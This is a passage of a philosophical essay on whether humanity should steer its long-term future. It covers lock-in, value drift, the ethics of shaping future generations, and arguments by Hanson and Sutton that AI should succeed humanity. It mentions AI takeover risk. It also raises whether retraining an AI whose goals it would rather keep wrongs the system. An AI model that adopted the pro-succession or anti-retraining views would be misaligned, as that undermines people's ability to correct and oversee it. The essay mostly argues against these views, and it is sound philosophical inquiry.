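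MacAskill thinks such a dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic, and could avoid ever hearing a moral argument he disliked. So we should divide the 0.2 chance of control by who would hold it. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that people in general share control and a 0.15 chance that a small group seizes it. A 0.1 risk of an AI takeover lowers the chance of shared control to 0.045. Preventing every AI takeover would raise it to 0.05. Turning a third of the human seizures of power into shared control would instead raise it to 0.09.

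Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, by MacAskill and Assadi, gives an example of how protecting humanity's survival can conflict with keeping its options open. In this example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian rule and make all future civilization 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100 points, its expected value would be 95 with that government and 99 without it.

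They suggest postponing some irreversible decisions and requiring countries to renew major treaties from time to time. A treaty on who may own other star systems, for example, could lapse after thirty years unless its members voted to keep it. People who are children when their governments sign it would then get a say.

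## Whether wanting to control humanity's future is a mistake

Some writers object to any large-scale attempt to shape the future. Their objection can extend even to a treaty that lapses after thirty years, because it still affects what later people can do. They argue that such attempts are futile because nobody can foresee the results, that they are dangerous because they require too much power, or that they wrong the people, and perhaps the machines, who will live in that future. None of these arguments depends on whether humanity is in control now.

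### Choosing without foresight

Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), thinks people can't foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printed books could have known what printing would lead to. He credits printing with making the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also with spreading the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He also warns that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent world, so people who argue about the far future for long enough tend to become pessimistic.

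The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the course of history depends partly on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance. For example, anyone in 1850 who could have described exactly how a radio works would already have invented it. If Popper and Cowen are right, humanity has no adequate model of its long-run future and can't reliably steer towards a particular version of it.

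Cowen goes further and concludes that people should "take the plunge" with AI. Scott Alexander called this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He pointed out that if astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching Earth, nobody would know what was about to happen, but that would be no reason to relax. Also, when there are many possible disasters, the chance of at least one can be fairly high even if each is unlikely. If there were twenty independent ways for AI to ruin the future, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 33%.

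Cowen argues more convincingly that things can't stay as they are. He thinks the calm that most living Americans have known was going to end anyway, so they might as well get the benefits of AI in return for the upheaval. But he also says that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that AI could prolong American dominance. A radical agnostic can't justify those predictions, and if Cowen is allowed to make them, so are people who predict that AI will go badly.

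Whether waiting is better than going ahead depends largely on what people would learn in the meantime. Suppose a technology is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 points or to cost 100, and that nobody can undo it. Going ahead now is worth 0 on average. Suppose that waiting ten years costs 10 points and allows a test that gives the right answer with probability *q*. If people then go ahead only when the test is favourable, waiting is worth

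50 × (2q − 1) − 10

which is more than 0 if *q* is above 0.6. A test no better than a coin toss would waste the 10 points, while a perfect one would make waiting worth 40.

Cowen could reply that people learn about technologies mainly by using them, as they did with printing. But sometimes they can take precautions while they learn. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that moved genes between species. The next year, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which they relaxed as the dangers proved smaller than they had feared. They couldn't have predicted what genetic engineering would lead to over the next fifty years, but avoiding the release of a dangerous organism took much less foresight than choosing the best future for biology would have.

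Even a decision to avoid something can be a mistake. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, says that about fifty years ago people thought they could picture a future of nuclear energy unusually clearly, and in effect voted against it. He suggests that progress has depended partly on people not seeing what was coming, because they would have voted against most changes they foresaw. He expects progress to stop if people now reject each new technology they can foresee. This is a good reason to use a veto sparingly, but it doesn't show that people should never use one. Few would want the biologists of 1974 to have known less about the risks.

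### A power that could steer the world

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper criticised "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Such a plan gives a few people great power for a long time. Because such a large change is bound to hurt many people, the planners have to ignore or silence complaints, and then they can't find out what is going wrong. If they change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

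In July 1959, during China's Great Leap Forward, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned Mao Zedong in a private letter that the campaign was causing serious problems. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign. The famine killed tens of millions of people.

A power that could steer the whole world would make such mistakes harder to escape, because nobody could flee abroad or see how another country did things. It could also make a generation's errors permanent. In 1927, the US Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people it considered unfit, and many scientists and reformers at the time approved. If those supporters had been able to make their values permanent, later generations could not have repealed such laws.

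Carlsmith sees a similar danger in some of the best-known writing about AI. Alexander ends *Meditations on Moloch* by proposing a "Gardener over the entire universe", who would stop competition from destroying what people value. Alexander himself says perfect coordination from above means you "risk Stalin", while a world without any central authority gets stuck in races nobody wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear that AI will kill everyone, thinks somebody may have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a deadly version. His example of the power this would take is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he doesn't actually advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else somebody with that much power could do.

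Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, fears that central authorities set up to control AI will either slow everything down or abuse their power and "become authoritarian", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He would rather spread decisions among many bodies that cooperate.

These dangers are good reasons to limit what people try to control. Popper favoured small, reversible reforms aimed at definite evils such as disease or unemployment. He also thought people should worry less about who ought to rule and more about how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. But his method works only if people survive their mistakes and can still correct them. A takeover by misaligned AI might leave people no chance to try again, so Popper's reasons for preferring small reforms also support using some power to prevent such mistakes.

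Keeping options open can require firm rules too. In March 1933, the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, however many people want it. This took one option away from later Germans so that they could keep the others. The drafters had to decide which options mattered most, so the rule isn't neutral. But they didn't need to foresee what Germany would be like a century later, and courts and rival parties can enforce the rule without an all-powerful ruler.

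### One generation's power over the next

Even safe and successful control can wrong the people it affects. Nyholm argues that whether control is good depends on who is controlling whom. Many philosophers think self-control is good in itself, as part of virtue or human dignity. Controlling another adult is usually bad in itself, though controlling one's own child can be good.

Controlling humanity's future is partly like controlling oneself and partly like controlling someone else. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without going to them. This is self-control, but if he had arranged for his great-grandchildren to spend their lives tied to masts, he would have been controlling other people. "Humanity should take control of its own future" sounds like a call for self-control, but most of the people it would bind haven't been born.

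C. S. Lewis made this objection in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. Anyone who can pay may travel by aeroplane, for instance, but the owners can refuse to carry them, and an air force can bomb them. When such power lasts, it becomes the power of earlier generations over later ones. Lewis imagined a generation that could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Those descendants might inherit wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how they would use the machines. Lewis called the few people who would make these decisions the "Conditioners".

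Teachers have always tried to shape children. Lewis noted that the philosopher John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry. Lewis thought such plans had mostly failed because mothers, nurses and the children themselves were stubborn. He also thought that past teachers had answered to the same moral law they taught, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. He thought Conditioners who no longer believed in any such law would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

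Carlsmith replied to Lewis in January 2024, in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who will care only about making paperclips. You can divert it towards another button, which will create Bob, who will love joy and beauty. Diverting the boulder doesn't brainwash Alice, because she never exists, and Bob will be glad you did it. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she slept would be brainwashing. Carlsmith says that influencing future generations is almost always like choosing between Alice and Bob, because our actions affect who is born.

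He also denies that there is a fixed amount of freedom, which would mean that the more earlier people use, the less later people have. Suppose you create Bob because you know he will use a certain machine to make joy. When he uses it, he still acts for his own reasons, and nobody forces him. If you learned tomorrow that someone had created you because you would have the goals you have now, you would still be as free as ever to quit your job and join a circus.

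This is a good answer to the claim that Bob is a slave, but it doesn't remove the worry about power. A government could choose which embryos its citizens had, and always choose ones that would grow up to like the government. Each citizen would be as free as Bob and just as glad to exist. They would all vote for the government at every election, so it would have settled the results in advance without altering anyone's brain. Carlsmith accepts that people can shape future values tyrannically, and gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself.

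Nobody can entirely avoid shaping other people's values. A small child has few settled values for her parents to respect, so if they teach her to share, they help to make her someone who thinks sharing is good. With people who already have values, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they consent, whether they understand what they are agreeing to and whether they can refuse. The method matters as well. He doesn't mind if others try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but he would mind very much if they did it by adjusting his neurons.

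AI developers do something closer to adjusting neurons. When they train a model, they directly change the numbers that determine how it behaves, and they may continue after it has acquired goals that it would rather keep. If AI systems can be wronged, this looks more like altering Alice than like creating Bob. Nyholm calls this kind of problem a control dilemma, because failing to control such a system might be unsafe and controlling it might be wrong. He doubts that robots will ever be persons, though, and is mainly concerned with what complete control over a machine that looks and acts like a human being would symbolise. He thinks people should avoid building such machines without a very strong reason.

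Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that AI systems could have interests of their own. He thinks it could still be right to change a system's values to stop it from killing people. If a Nazi were about to murder five children, he argues, it would be acceptable to shoot him with a dart that made him permanently kind, even though he would never have agreed to it. But it would be wrong to do this to a harmless eccentric who only stacked boxes of paperclips in his garden. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the need for safety wouldn't justify turning peaceful AI systems into perfect servants.

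### Are AIs our descendants?

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson argues that people who fear AI are turning against their own family, because future AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean anything that passes on behaviour, including culture. Developers are giving AI systems human tendencies such as friendship, laughter and a love of liberty, and he expects those systems to pass these tendencies on to the AIs they build. He says it would be a huge evolutionary mistake to fight our descendants because they are strange. He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case those who settle in space come to dominate those who stay.

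Even if this is correct as biology, it doesn't determine what we ought to care about. A childless woman who leaves her money to a hospital instead of her nephews isn't doing anything wrong, though she may be making an evolutionary mistake. And if there were good evidence that people who settled in space would come back and kill everyone on Earth, it would be reasonable to try to stop them, even if they were our descendants.

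Hanson also accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, which means treating it as an alien enemy just because it is different. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
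2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So the greater fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken difference for danger. But some differences justify fear, such as a neighbour's desire to murder people. He adds that the people most worried about AI generally don't mind that it runs on silicon. So the argument depends on premise 2. Hanson supports that premise by claiming that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us.

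Carlsmith thinks the first of these claims needs more argument. AI systems could do human jobs without having humanlike values, and laws that protect people now may stop protecting them if AI systems have most of the power. A commenter on the essay defended another part of Hanson's view, that AIs may not see themselves as on the same side. Clever people could in theory unite against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. Similar divisions among AIs would make a coordinated takeover less likely. But one group can displace another without coordinating, as farmers displaced foragers across most of the world.

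### What the ancient Greeks would think

Hanson's claim about future humans rests on his view of value drift and is harder to dismiss. He asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't manage to replace us with people more like themselves. If we are, it seems unfair to try to make our descendants more like us.

Carlsmith replies that being glad of this proves nothing. Almost anyone will be glad that nobody arranged for someone with different values to exist instead. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we hadn't interfered. They would be glad because of their values, whether or not we had acted well.

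He suggests asking whether the *Greeks* would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. Suppose we could explain to him why it is wrong, and he came to agree. Then if he had found a way to prevent people from ever abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. On this view, the Greeks did well to leave the future alone because later people reasoned their way to values the Greeks would have accepted too.

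Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values change. If he is right, the Greeks might still be horrified by us after hearing all our arguments. And if we likewise left our descendants alone, we should expect their world to horrify us, however carefully we thought about it. Carlsmith therefore concludes, contrary to Hanson, that if values will otherwise drift until the future contains nothing we would care about even on reflection, anyone who wants a good future has a reason to seek *more* control over it. That control needn't lock in today's opinions, because we could leave room for changes we would come to endorse.

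This reply is convincing against the idea that drift must be fine because we like its results so far. It is less useful as a guide to what to do, because the Greeks disagreed with one another. Alcidamas, an orator of the fourth century BC, said that nature had made no one a slave, and the slaves themselves presumably agreed. We would have to decide which Greeks' views should count, and anyone who tried to guide the future by the values of people today would face the same problem. A reason to want more control also doesn't give anyone a right to take it, or a safe way of doing so.

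Hanson could say instead that every past generation was confident of some things that later ones rejected, so ours probably is too. That seems true, and it is a reason to let later people correct us. But values that drift may move away from the truth as easily as towards it, so the chance that we're wrong doesn't justify letting values change however they happen to.

### How far should distrust go?

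Carlsmith says he remains uncomfortable about trying to control what future people value, and that discussions of AI should make people uncomfortable about this. In his next essay, he explains why the discomfort should grow. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so a very powerful AI system with almost the right goals could still produce a worthless future. For example, if its makers forgot to include a dislike of boredom, it might repeat one perfect experience for ever. But people's values also differ from each other. Two friends might give to the same charities today, even though one wants as much happiness as possible in the world and the other wants as little suffering as possible. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with joyful beings and the second might empty it.

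If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, I can't trust anyone else with it. I can't trust myself next year either, since I might read a book that changes my mind. Carlsmith says that even Yudkowsky doesn't go this far, but the reasoning leads in that direction unless there is a reason to reject it. One reason could be that most people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, though Carlsmith says nobody has shown this.

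Carlsmith thinks we should be wary of judging people, or AI systems, by what they would do with unlimited power. People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them has it. In a lecture summing up the series (Carlsmith 2024), he describes a neighbour who listens to noise music in his back yard. You may not rearrange the yard just because you have thought of a more valuable use for it, but you may stop him from torturing someone there. Carlsmith wants people to draw on such habits of tolerance when they deal with AI systems, though he accepts that tolerance needs power to protect it. If a variety of AI systems had nearly all the power and none of them cared about people, people would probably fare badly, even without a single AI dictator.

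One commenter thought this still made different values sound too threatening. If people were worse off whenever someone with different values and some power joined the world, population growth would be bad for them, because every baby reduces their share of power, but it doesn't seem to be. The commenter admitted that AI systems might be another matter if they were warlike or weren't part of our culture. Babies also take about twenty years to grow up, which gives everyone else time to influence them.

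### Those who would welcome a successor

Some people think humans should be willing to give up their place at the top. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to people who have augmented themselves with it, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that could decide how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
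3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's first step is very close to the no-control objection. The argument doesn't show that succession would be good, and he says it could turn out well or badly. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. In *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

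Sutton also questions whether people should try to control the long-run future at all. He told Patel that most people have no say over who controls atom bombs or states, but do have some control over their own lives and families. He would rather they worked towards local goals. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future must go the way one wants, because other people want something else, which leads to conflict.

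Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be like them. He also said that being dissatisfied with the present isn't enough, since a Russian in the 1900s could reasonably have wanted change but should have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. Patel suggested treating AI systems as good parents treat their children, by teaching them honesty and integrity without planning their careers. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and added that change should be voluntary.

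Succession probably could not be voluntary for everyone, because nobody can build a successor to humanity that takes over only from the people who want one. Replacing people against their will is at least as aggressive as insisting that humans stay in charge.

Sutton also objects to control on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. If they have interests, he may well be right. But opponents of slavery wanted to free slaves, not to have them replace everyone else. AI systems could likewise have rights without the power to decide what happens to humans.

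Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes as an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. He also hosts a podcast series on the subject, where his guests have included Carlsmith (*A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*). In a conversation recorded in January, Wright (2026) and Faggella discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. So Faggella isn't asking people to stop trying to control the future. Anyone who wants only a worthy successor must be able to recognise one and stop the others, which might take more control than keeping humans in charge.

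The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that if moral standing depends on pleasure and pain, a machine successor capable of far more happiness than a human being might deserve much greater weight in our decisions. Even so, it might have no right to replace us, just as someone who enjoys life twice as much as you do has no right to take your house.

*Alignment and succession* gives a similar reply, that people may protect themselves and their descendants without justifying this in objective terms. A commenter pointed out that somebody might love an AI and, for ordinary reasons, want it as an heir instead of having children. That would be a good reason to let this person leave the AI some money, but not to let it inherit the world from everyone else.

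Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take an intermediate position in *Human Extinction and AI*. They hold that humanity has absolute value and that we should preserve it. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, they think a successor that could hand down what was valuable about humanity might be useful. Planning for a successor doesn't require wanting humanity to end, just as people can write a will without wanting to die.

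*The Memetics of AI Successionism* looks at why such views spread. It suggests, for example, that replacement seems less tragic to people who believe humans are cruel and irrational. This explanation may be true, but people can hold a correct belief for bad reasons. A critic could similarly say that people who want humans to stay in charge just enjoy being in charge.

### If we step back, who decides?

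If we follow Sutton's advice and attend only to our own lives, something else will still determine what the future is like. Carlsmith points out in his reply to Lewis that either other people or chance and competition will shape future values. Lewis would presumably call those other people Conditioners too. Chance and competition can't be tyrants, but they produced smallpox and cancer. Carlsmith thinks it can be wise in many cases to leave the future to other people or to chance and competition, but he sees no reason to think this is always better than trying to influence it ourselves.

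Sometimes a person can't avoid making a difference. Germans become organ donors only if they sign up, while Austrians are donors unless they object. In 2003, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that about 12% of Germans counted as donors, compared with more than 99% of Austrians. Each government needed some rule for people who had said nothing, and either rule would affect the number of donors. Similarly, if an AI company decides not to give its model any particular values, the model will still pick some up from its training text and rewards, and nobody will have checked those values.

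Forethought makes a case for handing many important decisions to AI systems that would revise their values after careful philosophical thought. It expects such systems to make much better decisions than people, and argues that locking in something close to today's values would probably lose almost all of the future's potential value. Handing over these decisions would be a way to give up control, but someone would still have to choose the systems, judge whether their thinking was careful enough, and decide whether people could take the decisions back.

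A father who lets his daughter choose her own career also gives up control, but he knows who will decide instead, and she has a better claim to decide than he does. People alive today could leave the future to later generations for the same reason. They would then have to make sure that no government, company or AI system decided it before those generations were old enough to choose.
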